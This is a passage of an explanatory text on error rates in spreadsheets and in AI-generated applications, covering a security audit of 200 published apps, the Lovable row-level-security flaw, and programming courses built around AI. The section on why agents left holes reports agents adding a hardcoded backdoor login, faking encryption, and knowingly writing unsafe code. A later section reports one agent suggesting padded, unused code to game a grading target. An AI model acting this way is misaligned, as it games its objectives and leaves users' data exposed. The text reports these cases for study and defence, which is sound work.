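Audits are a better guide than stories like Lemkin's to how often programs fail. An auditor examines programs already in use and counts the faults in each one. The longest series of such audits covers spreadsheets, and most people who make spreadsheets never trained as programmers.

### Two ways of counting spreadsheet errors

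*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines audits of 85 spreadsheets that organizations were using. Each inspection took several days, and the inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Researchers who later audited another 50 working spreadsheets measured the share of formulas that were faulty instead, and found mistakes in only about 1% to 2% of formulas.

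The results sound very different, but they fit together, because a large spreadsheet gives its maker many chances to slip. If each formula has a chance *e* of being wrong, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, the chance that at least one of *n* formulas is wrong is

**1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 22% in a spreadsheet with 25 formulas and 63% in one with 100. At an error rate of 2%, the chance for 100 formulas is 87%. Real spreadsheets are often much larger. Panko cites a collection from the energy company Enron that averaged more than 2,200 formula cells per spreadsheet, though many of those would have been copies of the same formula.

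Neither figure shows how many spreadsheets gave a seriously wrong answer. An error may change a total by a penny or affect a cell that nobody uses. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and their clients may have sent in the spreadsheets that worried them.

Professional programmers make mistakes about as often as people who build spreadsheets. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko compiled, 967 people who built spreadsheets alone got 3.9% of the cells wrong. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines had errors, though the comparison is rough because a cell isn't quite equivalent to a line of code. But professionals usually have a team of other people check their code, because a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors.

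Experience helps less than most people expect. According to Panko, beginners typically make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people, and the advantage stops growing after about six months. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet users checked a spreadsheet faster than others but found no more of its errors. So the translator would still need to test her invoice tool even if she learned Python and wrote it by hand.

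### An average that left out five countries

The best-known spreadsheet error is in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper compared economic growth with government debt in 20 rich countries. It reported that growth from 1946 to 2009 averaged −0.1% in years when a country's debt was above 90% of its annual output, and about 3% or 4% when debt was lower.

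Politicians who wanted to cut government spending widely cited the paper. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, according to Herndon, Ash and Pollin's *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, could not reproduce the result from the data the economists had put online. His professor, Robert Pollin, took about a month to believe him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. The countries filled rows 30 to 49, but the formula for the average stopped at row 44, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

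Only Belgium made a difference to the high-debt average. Austria and Denmark never had debts that large, and the economists had separately excluded the years in which Australia and Canada did. These are the numbers that went into the average, with Belgium added at the end:

| Country | Average growth in its high-debt years |
|---|---|
| Greece | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 2.4% |
| Italy | 1.0% |
| Japan | 0.7% |
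| New Zealand | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2.4% |
| United States | −2.0% |
| **Average of these seven** | **−0.1%** |
| Belgium | 2.6% |
| **Average with Belgium** | **0.3%** |

Somebody also miscopied New Zealand's figure as −7.9% instead of −7.6%. The figure had far too much influence on the average because it covers a single year, 1951, but counts as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years. When Herndon and colleagues restored the missing years and gave every year equal weight, average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%.

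The World Economic Forum's guide is therefore wrong to blame the negative figure on the Excel error alone. In their *Errata* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff accept the error and put its effect on this average at 0.3 percentage points. They had already said in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* that the error didn't significantly affect their central message. They also called it "sobering" that they had missed it despite their efforts to be careful.

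Nobody can say how much harm the mistake did, because governments might have cut spending anyway. But it went unnoticed for three years in a paper that many economists had read, even though anyone with the file could have found it without programming, by counting 15 countries in an average that was supposed to cover 20. The translator can add the same check to her invoice tool by having it show how many invoices went into each total.

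### Why people kept using spreadsheets

Panko blames overconfidence. People are unaware of most of the errors they make but remember the ones they catch, so they think they have been thorough. In a passage reproduced in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2015), he describes a corporate officer who accepted the error rates but thought it impractical to inspect every spreadsheet. Panko took the officer to mean that the company should keep basing critical decisions on bad numbers.

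The officer had a point about ordinary spreadsheets. Several days of inspection make sense for a bank's loan model but not for an office party sign-up list. Without a spreadsheet, people would often have done the sums by hand, and made mistakes that way too. Most spreadsheets were good enough for their purpose, and most personal software that people make with AI probably is too.

This defense is weaker for a program on the public internet. A spreadsheet error does harm when somebody happens to rely on the wrong cell, but strangers search websites for security holes and can exploit the ones they find.

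### An audit of 200 published applications

In an audit first released in June 2026, Deng and colleagues looked for such holes in the open-source applications whose deployment rate came up at the start. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project and found 74,800 projects. Removing those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not really applications left 38,078. Of these, they kept the 9,041 in which an AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code.

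They then drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were running in public, and audited them in several steps:

1. Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined every application. This produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities, or security holes.
2. Deng and colleagues merged the duplicates and dropped any hole that the AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125.
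3. Another agent tried to exploit each hole with a harmless test on the live site, and 1,287 remained.
4. Two people with security expertise checked these independently and kept a hole only if both thought an attacker could use it.

Deng and colleagues found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications. Of those applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the typical affected application had six. They rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity. To check for vulnerabilities they had missed, they asked two outside researchers to audit 20 applications without seeing the results, and the outside researchers found no others.

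Checking matters because raw scanner counts can be misleading. In *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues report that a scanner detected 970 issues in seven early prototypes, or about 139 each. Deng and colleagues, who studied mostly larger programs, confirmed an average of about six issues per application.

As with spreadsheets, the result sounds milder when counted another way. The 200 applications had 0.41 holes per thousand lines of code, though an attacker may need only one serious hole.

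The audit can't show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because Deng and colleagues had no matching set of human-written applications. They cite far lower figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security. One common kind of hole appears in 64% of the audited applications and 3.74% of OWASP's. But they warn against comparing the figures directly, since OWASP covers different applications and finds holes in different ways.

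The makers of the applications are also unknown. The sample would include a professional who lets Claude Code write everything as well as a teacher who has never seen code. All 200 were web applications with public code and addresses, so the 91% is weak evidence about the translator's invoice tool.

### How a database gives strangers its contents

The most common kind of security hole, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. One example is a flaw in applications built with Lovable, listed as CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalog of security flaws.

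Suppose the swimming club's volunteer had built her membership app with Lovable. On many websites, the visitor's browser sends requests to a server, where code decides what to fetch from the database. Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's applications sent requests from the browser straight to the database, using a key that anybody could see. That is safe only if the database itself has rules about who may read or change each row, which programmers call row-level security.

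In the club's table of members, each row holds one person's address. This is what happens when someone asks for the whole table:

| Rules on the table | What a stranger gets | What a logged-in member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Every address | Every address |
| Switched on, with a rule that lets everyone read | Every address | Every address |
| Switched on, with no rule written | Nothing | Nothing, so the app seems broken |
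| Switched on, with a rule that a row's user must match the person asking | Nothing | Her own address |

The volunteer would not notice the difference between the safe table and the ones that leak, because the app's pages request only the member's own row. An attacker can edit that request to fetch every row. She would notice a problem only with the table that has no rule, because the app would look broken, and a careless repair would let everyone read that table.

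Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, found the flaw on March 20, 2025, in a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes changing one request and getting the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. By the next day, he and a colleague had run a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. It worked on 170 of them, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

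That is much lower than 64%, but Palmer's script tried only one technique, on home pages, without logging in, whereas Deng and colleagues read the code and looked for every kind of access fault.

People could also write to some of the databases. In May, Palmer added a false record to the LinkedIn site showing that he had paid. He had a commercial reason to criticize Lovable, but an engineer at another company, Palantir, had independently found the same flaw in April. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

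Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. According to the official US record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the company holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. But Lovable designed its tool so that the browser connects directly to the database, and a customer like the volunteer may never have heard of a row-level rule.

### Why the agents left holes

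Deng and colleagues examined the history of each security hole to see how it got into the program. They sorted the causes into memory, objective and knowledge defects.

Memory defects, which account for 13.5% of the holes, arise when the agent loses track of something as the program grows. In one application, the agent added a check for a valid key to a new set of functions but not to eleven older ones. In another, it put off checking passwords until the database had somewhere to store them, and left a note to add the check later. It never added the check, so the published login page let people in without a password.

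Objective defects (23.1%) occur when an agent prioritizes making a program work over making it safe. One agent couldn't get a login to work, so it added a second login with a fixed username and password in the code. Another "encrypted" users' access tokens with a method anyone can reverse, and noted in a comment that it was for a demo.

Knowledge defects (63.4%) happen when neither the agent nor the user deals with a security need. Most came from rules the user hadn't stated and the agent hadn't applied, such as checking permissions on the server or cleaning up what visitors type before showing it on a page. Some came from steps the agent left to the user. One agent backed up a database and assumed the user would keep the copies out of the public code, but the user published them, including names, e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords.

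Learning to code would help with some of these faults. Someone who read the login code would see the unfinished note about passwords. But many of the unstated rules concern security, and an introductory Python course may never mention them.

### Requests that made programs safer

Deng and colleagues also tested whether other tools or requests would have prevented the holes. They chose 70 of them, restored each program to its state before the hole appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. In the basic setup, they used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request such as a beginner might write. They then changed one thing at a time and ran each version 210 times:

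| Change to the basic setup | Runs in which the hole came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asked for code that was ready for production | 11.0% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

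Asking for production-ready code, which anyone can do, helped most. It worked especially well against unstated rules, where the share of runs with the hole fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The detailed technical instructions made things much worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own security judgment. The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so this doesn't show that people who can program get worse results. It suggests that a beginner who has picked up some technical vocabulary shouldn't dictate details she doesn't fully understand.

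Even 11% is a high rate when a program can go wrong in several places. If an application had six such places, each independent of the others, it would have none of the six holes about 17% of the time in the basic setup and 50% of the time with the request for production-ready code. The experiment also checked each case only for the original hole, and an agent may create new ones.

In about a fifth of the runs where the security hole came back, the agent had identified the risk but wrote the unsafe code anyway, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A comment doesn't help someone who never reads the code, so Deng and colleagues want agents to resolve such a risk before continuing.

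### What platforms can check for their users

Companies that sell app builders can do some of this for all their customers at once, as Replit did when it separated customers' live databases from their experimental ones. Lovable added a security scan on April 24, 2025. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether a table had an access rule, so it would have passed a table whose rule let everyone read it.

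There is little public evidence on how well the defaults and scans of 2026 work, and it isn't very encouraging. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, an undated post by a company that sells security products, reports that app builders have improved their defaults but wrong or incomplete row-level rules are still the most common fault in its scans. Deng and colleagues compared their Lovable projects with those made in Claude Code, a general coding agent, and found security holes about equally common in both. Some of the Lovable projects may have been older than the scan.

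An access rule can also be present but reversed. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* summarizes a February 2026 report on a Lovable-built app for setting exams and managing grades. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in the app, including a function that blocked legitimate users and let strangers in. The app had exposed data on more than 18,000 people, and Lovable had been featuring it on its Discover page.

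A scan can't fully determine whether an access rule is right, because that depends on what the owner wants. A club may want all members to see each other's phone numbers, or only the committee to see them. The platform can require a rule and warn about one that lets everyone read the data. The volunteer still has to say who should see what, which she can do in plain English, and then check that the app follows her instructions.

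### Programs that stay on their maker's computer

Most of these holes matter only if somebody else can reach the program. The translator's invoice tool has no login to bypass and no database that takes requests from the internet. Broken access control, injection (where a program treats what a visitor types as a command) and login failures made up 60% of the holes that Deng and colleagues found, and few of them would let a stranger into her tool.

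A private program can still go wrong in the way spreadsheets do. It may use the wrong tax rate or leave out the last five rows, and a security scan would not detect either error. It can also lose data, as Lemkin's app did, and there may be no company that can restore a file on a laptop. The translator should keep a copy of her records somewhere the agent can't change, and let the agent work on another copy.

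Some security risks remain too. The tool may depend on a library to which someone has added malicious code, or open a malicious file from a client. If the translator backs up her code to a public GitHub repository, she may also publish an API key or her clients' names.

A program meant for a few people may be reachable by many more. If an app for two parents and a nanny keeps the baby's schedule in an online database so that their three phones can share it, a stranger may also be able to send requests to that database. Caswell's one-minute way of putting a file online makes it very easy to turn a private program into a public one. When that happens, it is a good time to ask what the program stores and who could access it.

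### Cheaper attacks and cheaper audits

Automation makes it even less safe for people who build something small to assume, as they often do, that nobody would bother to attack it. A script that tries every site it can find will also try the swimming club's. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged in June 2025 that attackers could automate attacks on the Lovable flaw, according to the record at GCVE (2025). Palmer's script got through more than 1,600 projects in about a day, regardless of what they were for.

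Newer AI models can do more than use one known trick. The agents in Deng and colleagues' audit read unfamiliar programs and found many different security holes. Examining each of the 200 applications four times took 128.47 hours of computing in total, or less than 40 minutes per application. An attacker could do the same with any application whose code is public.

The owner can use the same method even if her code isn't public, and she can run the audit before anyone's address is in the database. She also doesn't need to judge every warning herself, because an agent can test each suspected hole. In Deng and colleagues' audit, human experts confirmed 92% of the suspected holes that remained after an agent's tests. They didn't recheck the ones the agent had dismissed, so some of those may have been real. Still, an AI can now do most of the work that the volunteer would once have needed a security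 specialist to do.

The volunteer has to ask for more than a quick look, though. When Deng and colleagues had an agent review its own changes, the holes came back almost as often as before. Their audit used separate agents with detailed security instructions. She could start a new session, give the agent a published set of such instructions, and have it try to read the members' table, first without logging in and then as an ordinary member. She should test with invented members and repeat the test whenever she changes the app, since a change can reopen a hole that an earlier one closed.

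A non-programmer who builds an application has to close every security hole, because an attacker needs only one. She may not hear about a new kind of attack until somebody has used it. Deng and colleagues advise people to treat these applications as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users. For a club's address list, a spreadsheet on the secretary's computer may work just as well.

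## Courses that teach programming with AI from the start

The swimming club's volunteer can check her membership app without writing code, but an ordinary programming course might teach her little of what she needs. Some teachers have therefore designed courses for people like her, who need more than access to a chatbot but less than a traditional introduction to programming. Students learn to break a problem into parts, read code, test it and direct an AI. They spend much less time on syntax, the rules of a language, such as where a colon is required.

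### The San Diego course

The best-documented course began at the University of California, San Diego, in the fall of 2023. Leo Porter, who teaches there, and Daniel Zingaro of the University of Toronto had written a textbook on programming in Python with an AI assistant and helped rebuild the university's first programming course around the book. In *AI gives nonprogrammers a boost in writing computer code*, Porter and Zingaro explain that they wanted to help end-user programmers, such as future teachers and lawyers. In the old courses, many of these students had struggled with colons and indentation and finished barely able to write a short function, let alone a program they could use.

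*CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues, 2024) describes the new course. It had 552 students, only about a third of whom were majoring in computing or a closely related subject. Students used GitHub Copilot from the first week. The teachers dropped several weeks of Python syntax and put less weight on writing code from scratch. They added prompting and problem decomposition (dividing a large task into small functions), and taught much more testing and debugging than before.

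For the first four weeks, students learned the basic parts of Python, such as variables, loops and lists, mainly by reading code and working out line by line what it does. In lectures, the instructor showed them wrong answers from Copilot and asked them to find the mistake or write a test that would expose it. Students then applied these skills to data, images and games. The final week covered chores such as merging a huge number of PDF files or finding duplicate pictures.

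Students also completed three projects with Copilot's help. They found a dataset online and wrote a program to answer a question about it, made a collage from their own images, and designed a text-based game. One neuroscience student built a tool that showed how age and other factors affect the risk of a stroke. Everyone had to hand in a diagram of their functions and a five-minute video, with at least three minutes on how one of the functions worked.

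The final exam had three parts:

| Task | Time | Share of exam marks | Copilot allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, explain, test and debug code | 90 minutes | 70% | No |
| Write four pieces of code | 45 minutes | 15% | No |
| Write one larger program, such as a simple spell-checker | 45 minutes | 15% | Yes |

Although the course encouraged students to use AI, about half of the grade came from exam questions they had to answer without it. The projects counted for only 10%.

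### What the students had learned

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared the San Diego students with beginners from before the AI era. The final exam included seven questions from an earlier international study. The students did about as well as the international average on most of them. They did about 11% better on a question that asked them to describe the purpose of some code in plain English, perhaps because they had practiced describing programs to Copilot.

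All seven questions, however, tested reading code rather than writing it. The teachers' impression in 2024 was that students were slightly worse at writing code from scratch than in earlier years, which is a small loss for a course that deliberately spent less time on that skill. The international comparison is also rough, since San Diego's students may have started out stronger or weaker than the average beginner.

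Among the 207 students with complete records, Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students averaged 8.4 points lower on exams than other students, after adjusting for factors such as income and earlier programming experience. Project grades, however, showed no significant gap. Vadaparty and colleagues find this promising, but note that nearly everyone got high project grades, which left little room for a gap. Still, projects are the better measure for students who will always have an AI available, as most end-user programmers now do.

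### Worries about relying on Copilot

At the end of the course, 59% of the students who answered a survey thought Copilot had helped them learn programming. But when Vadaparty and colleagues asked how students felt about working with it, about 25% wrote that they relied on it too much, and 14% wrote that it was getting in the way of their learning. One student, who had turned it off after two or three weeks, wrote, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot".

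The students' worry about over-reliance puzzled the researchers a little, because using AI was one of the aims of the course. They thought it would be strange to feel over-reliant on a debugger, for example. They suggest that banning Copilot from most exam questions made it look like a crutch. Many students also underestimated how much professionals used such tools: 43.8% thought professionals used them only rarely or sometimes. But Copilot, unlike a debugger, writes the program, and the students' worry fits their teachers' impression that they wrote code less well on their own.

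The teachers concluded that students should write a few small programs by themselves before getting Copilot. They also planned to label every homework question to show whether students should be able to answer it without AI, because some students had used Copilot heavily on exercises meant to prepare them for exams without it.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 students had to divide a program into functions small enough for Copilot to write, whereas a coding agent can now divide up the work itself. Dividing up a program is still useful for checking it, though. The shop owner whose agent gave the wrong discount could find the mistake more easily by testing the discount on its own.

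### Later courses and a randomized trial

Exam results have also changed little in newer courses. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that lets students use AI but interviews them about their code. Its students scored about 2% higher on the first exam than students in either of two earlier years. On the second exam, they scored almost the same as one earlier class and about 2% higher than the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. The interviews may have kept AI use from lowering scores, but no comparison class used AI without interviews.

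*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) likewise found that assignment scores and final grades stayed about the same while students' use of AI changed greatly. But students could resubmit each assignment until it passed all the tests, so assignment scores could hardly show a decline in what they could do alone.

The strongest recent study, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), is a randomized trial with 431 students. It tested four ways of teaching students to ask an AI for help with learning instead of for solutions, ranging from a two-sentence reminder to a multi-step exercise. The share of prompts or students showing the desired approach rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, depending on the method, and the gains lasted at least six weeks. Yet the four groups did equally well on the final exam, so learning to write better prompts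 did not by itself make these students better programmers. Since every group received some instruction, the trial can't show how students with none would have done.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), at Brown University, want to go further than the San Diego course. In *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, they call a coding agent a "flaky compiler" because it turns English into a working program, but less reliably than an ordinary compiler translates code. They argue that beginners must therefore learn skills that universities usually leave for later years, such as specifying exactly what a program should do and testing it thoroughly. For example, beginners can now have an agent make elaborate screen layouts, then try out each other's and discover that an attractive layout may be hard to use.

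Fisler and colleagues want graduates to be able to vouch for the software they make, which is close to what the swimming club needs from its volunteer. But they admit that teachers know little about teaching beginners the skills this requires, because teachers used to consider even testing too advanced for beginners.

### When agents write the specification as well

A specification states what a program must do, ideally in terms someone can check. For the club's app, one line might be "A logged-in member can open only her own address." If people write the specification and the agent writes the code, people should in theory stay in charge.

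*Is This Code Mine?*, a November 2026 study from Brazil, shows how this worked in one course. In September, 18 pairs of students at a Latin American university had a week to build an application with coding agents. The teacher required a written specification for each part before its code, and at least 100,000 lines of code in total. Most students were close to finishing their degrees, and about half had been programming for three to five years.

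The agents wrote at least 69% of the 277 specifications. The students declared only three as handwritten, and the records don't show who wrote the rest. One student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec". In the survey of 33 students, the typical student claimed credit for half of the ideas and a fifth of the code, and reported reading 30% of what the agent wrote.

More of these students felt able to direct an agent (61%) than to judge whether its code was correct (36%). Fifty-five percent did not believe they could debug an error without help. The same share said they couldn't modify their application without the agent, and 58% couldn't explain any part of the code to a colleague.

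These are the students' opinions of their own abilities, and nobody tested whether they were right. The assignment also made careful work almost impossible. The median project had about 11,000 lines and the median student spent eight hours on it, so even a student who did nothing but read the code would have had to read nearly 1,400 lines an hour. Several students blamed the size target for their lack of review.

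Only three teams reached 100,000 lines, and all three did so by adding code their applications never used. When a student asked how to reach the target, one agent suggested generating such code, and the resulting application had 742 real lines out of 137,733. Another agent warned its user that padding the code would deceive the teacher, but the team did it anyway.

The researchers recommend grading what students specify, review and can explain, rather than how much they deliver. Students who had read more of the agent's code reported knowing it better, but so did students who were more confident in their programming, so reading may not be the cause. The study's main lesson for other courses is that even students who have taken programming classes for years don't automatically check an agent's work, so teachers have to require it and leave time for it.

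### Whether people have to write code to read it

All the courses described so far rely on students being able to read code they didn't write. Gross thinks students can learn to read it only by writing their own: "if you want to read the code you must write the code." He still gives his students a file of instructions that makes a coding agent act like a teaching assistant, so that it explains ideas and helps them when they get stuck but doesn't do the assignment. He bases his claim about reading code on his experience as a teacher and programmer, and cites no test of it.

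The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, makes a similar case for children. Colligan, Griffiths and Cucuiat (2025), in *Why kids still need to learn to code*, offer five arguments:

- The world will still need skilled programmers, to direct AI and judge its code.
- Writing code is the best way to learn to program.
- Cheaper software will create more work for people who can program.
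- Coding is a form of literacy that gives people some power over digital systems.
- If fewer children learn to code, an even smaller group will shape technology.

The second argument matters most here. Colligan and colleagues think children learn by turning a loose idea into exact instructions, and that an AI which does this for them removes the useful difficulty. They compare teaching children to code with having them write stories, even though an AI could write better ones. The comparison is sensible, but it isn't evidence that coding teaches more than other exact work, such as writing test cases for an agent. They cite a general book on learning for their account of how expertise develops, but they don't cite a trial in which some children wrote code and others directed an AI.

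Their literacy argument is the one that applies to children who will never program for a living. They say that even a basic grasp of loops and conditions helps children see software as fallible and made by people, and makes them more likely to question an AI's decision. That may be true, but they cite no study for it. They end this argument with Rushkoff's "Program, or be programmed", although he now objects to that reading of his book.

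Parts of the paper have also become outdated since June 2025. It quotes a 2023 article's prediction that AI will not be able to write programs for new kinds of problems. But in 2026, OpenAI's models found new algorithms for multiplying integers, a problem experts had studied for decades.

Earlier research on students supports a weaker version of Gross's claim. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) summarizes studies showing that reading, tracing and writing code are related skills and that practicing one can improve another. In some of these studies, students who practiced tracing became better at writing, even if they could already trace well. So practice in reading code can improve writing, and people who want to read code may not have to begin by writing it.

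People don't always understand code even when they write it themselves. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), published before coding agents existed, found that students had trouble explaining their own programs.

The San Diego results come closest to showing whether people can learn to read code without writing it. Students there spent less time writing code than earlier classes and still read it about as well as the international average. But they did write some code, in labs, homework and exams, so the results suggest only that people can learn to read code with less writing.

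*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes it as still an open question, as of July 2026, whether beginners learn to find mistakes in code as well by reading and correcting it as by writing it. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning beginners to spend 40 hours on one or the other, then having both groups look for mistakes in programs they had never seen. The paper's author, a university teacher, has students look for errors planted in finished code, but also keeps a "permanent but small" amount of coding by hand.

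The answer also depends on how much code people need to read. Gross is training students to control large systems, but the translator may only need to find the line that sets her tax rate. She could probably learn to do that in an afternoon without writing any code.

### Teaching at a higher level

Lerner thinks that if AI is the next step away from the workings of the machine, teaching should move to a higher level too. In LernerPython's *We're all VCs now* (2026), he compares coding to the work of professional scribes and says coding may disappear as a separate occupation now that AI can do it. Software developers will then need other skills, such as knowing what customers want. But scribes lost their work because everyone else learned to write, so the comparison could equally support teaching everyone some code.

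In *Do programmers have a future?*, Lerner (2026) expects most organizations to have custom software and at least a part-time programmer to direct the agents that write it. His evidence is again largely his own year of coding with AI, including small programs he made to find missing receipts for his accountant.

Lerner's own teaching is more cautious than his argument about abstraction might suggest. LernerPython's *What your CS program doesn't teach you* advertises a three-day course for December 2026 in which students plan, test and review software built with Claude Code. It is for people finishing computing degrees who can already "write programs on your own". That requirement makes sense for job seekers who will have to explain their code to an interviewer, and it doesn't mean Lerner would require the same of someone who wants to sort receipts. But because the course doesn't admit beginners,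 it can't show that they can start at the higher level of abstraction.

### What schools and large programs have changed

Code.org, the non-profit behind the Hour of Code, replaced that event with the Hour of AI on December 8–12, 2025, according to THE Journal's *Code.org Reinvents Hour of Code as Hour of AI* (2025). On June 2, 2026, the organization became CodeAI. Its co-founder Hadi Partovi said that the focus of computer science used to be coding and "Today, the focus is AI", as GeekWire reported. GeekWire also notes that the organization has received nearly $60 million from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Ballmer Group. Three of these backers sell AI, which is a reason not to treat the change as independent evidence, though it doesn't make the change wrong.

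CodeAI still teaches programming. It says its new middle-school course, AI Discoveries, moves the unit on AI to near the beginning of the year and gives students an AI tutor in the programming units. CodeAI's *The Hour of AI* describes a 2026 activity in which high-school students each build a web application with AI as a "co-creator". An hour is hardly enough time for students to learn to check what they have built.

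The College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams that let American high-school students earn college credit, is also changing one of its computing courses. Its list of course changes says that AP Computer Science Principles "will be redesigned for the 2027-28 school year." According to details quoted in *College Board Delivers Another AI Ultimatum* (theodp, 2026), each student will build an application that uses AI and answer written exam questions about it, and schools must give every student access to an approved AI tool.

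From 2028–29, however, the College Board will require students to submit that project in a text-based language, not a block language such as Scratch. It says this will match introductory college courses. Students will therefore use more AI and also work with code that is less beginner-friendly.

Slashdot's *Amid AI Bans, Microsoft and OpenAI Plan a 'Joyful' Hour of AI* (2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States had recently banned generative AI, just as CodeAI made OpenAI the lead partner for its 2026 event. A student in a district that bans AI from high schools could not take the redesigned course.

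England, which put programming into its national curriculum in 2014, is also broadening the subject. In November 2025, a government review led by Becky Francis recommended replacing the computer science GCSE, an exam usually taken at 16, with a broader one in computing. The government accepted the recommendation.

Enrollment in computing degrees fell among both undergraduates and graduate students in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from American colleges. The evidence for a collapse is weaker. Lerner repeats a friend's estimate of a 40% drop at one public university in California, but adds that a published article gives a smaller figure.

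Students probably avoid these degrees mainly because they fear there will be no jobs. The same fear is changing training programs such as Launchpad Philly, which began teaching coding to Philadelphia high-school students and recent graduates in 2022. Redelmeier (2026), in *A program that taught Philly kids to code*, reports that it is rewriting its curriculum around AI skills because entry-level programming jobs have become scarce. Its director, Dannyelle Austin, said "we don't know what the jobs are". A shortage of programming jobs isn't a problem for people who want to program for themselves. Most of the San Diego students were already planning other careers when they signed up, and they could still use a program that merges PDF files.
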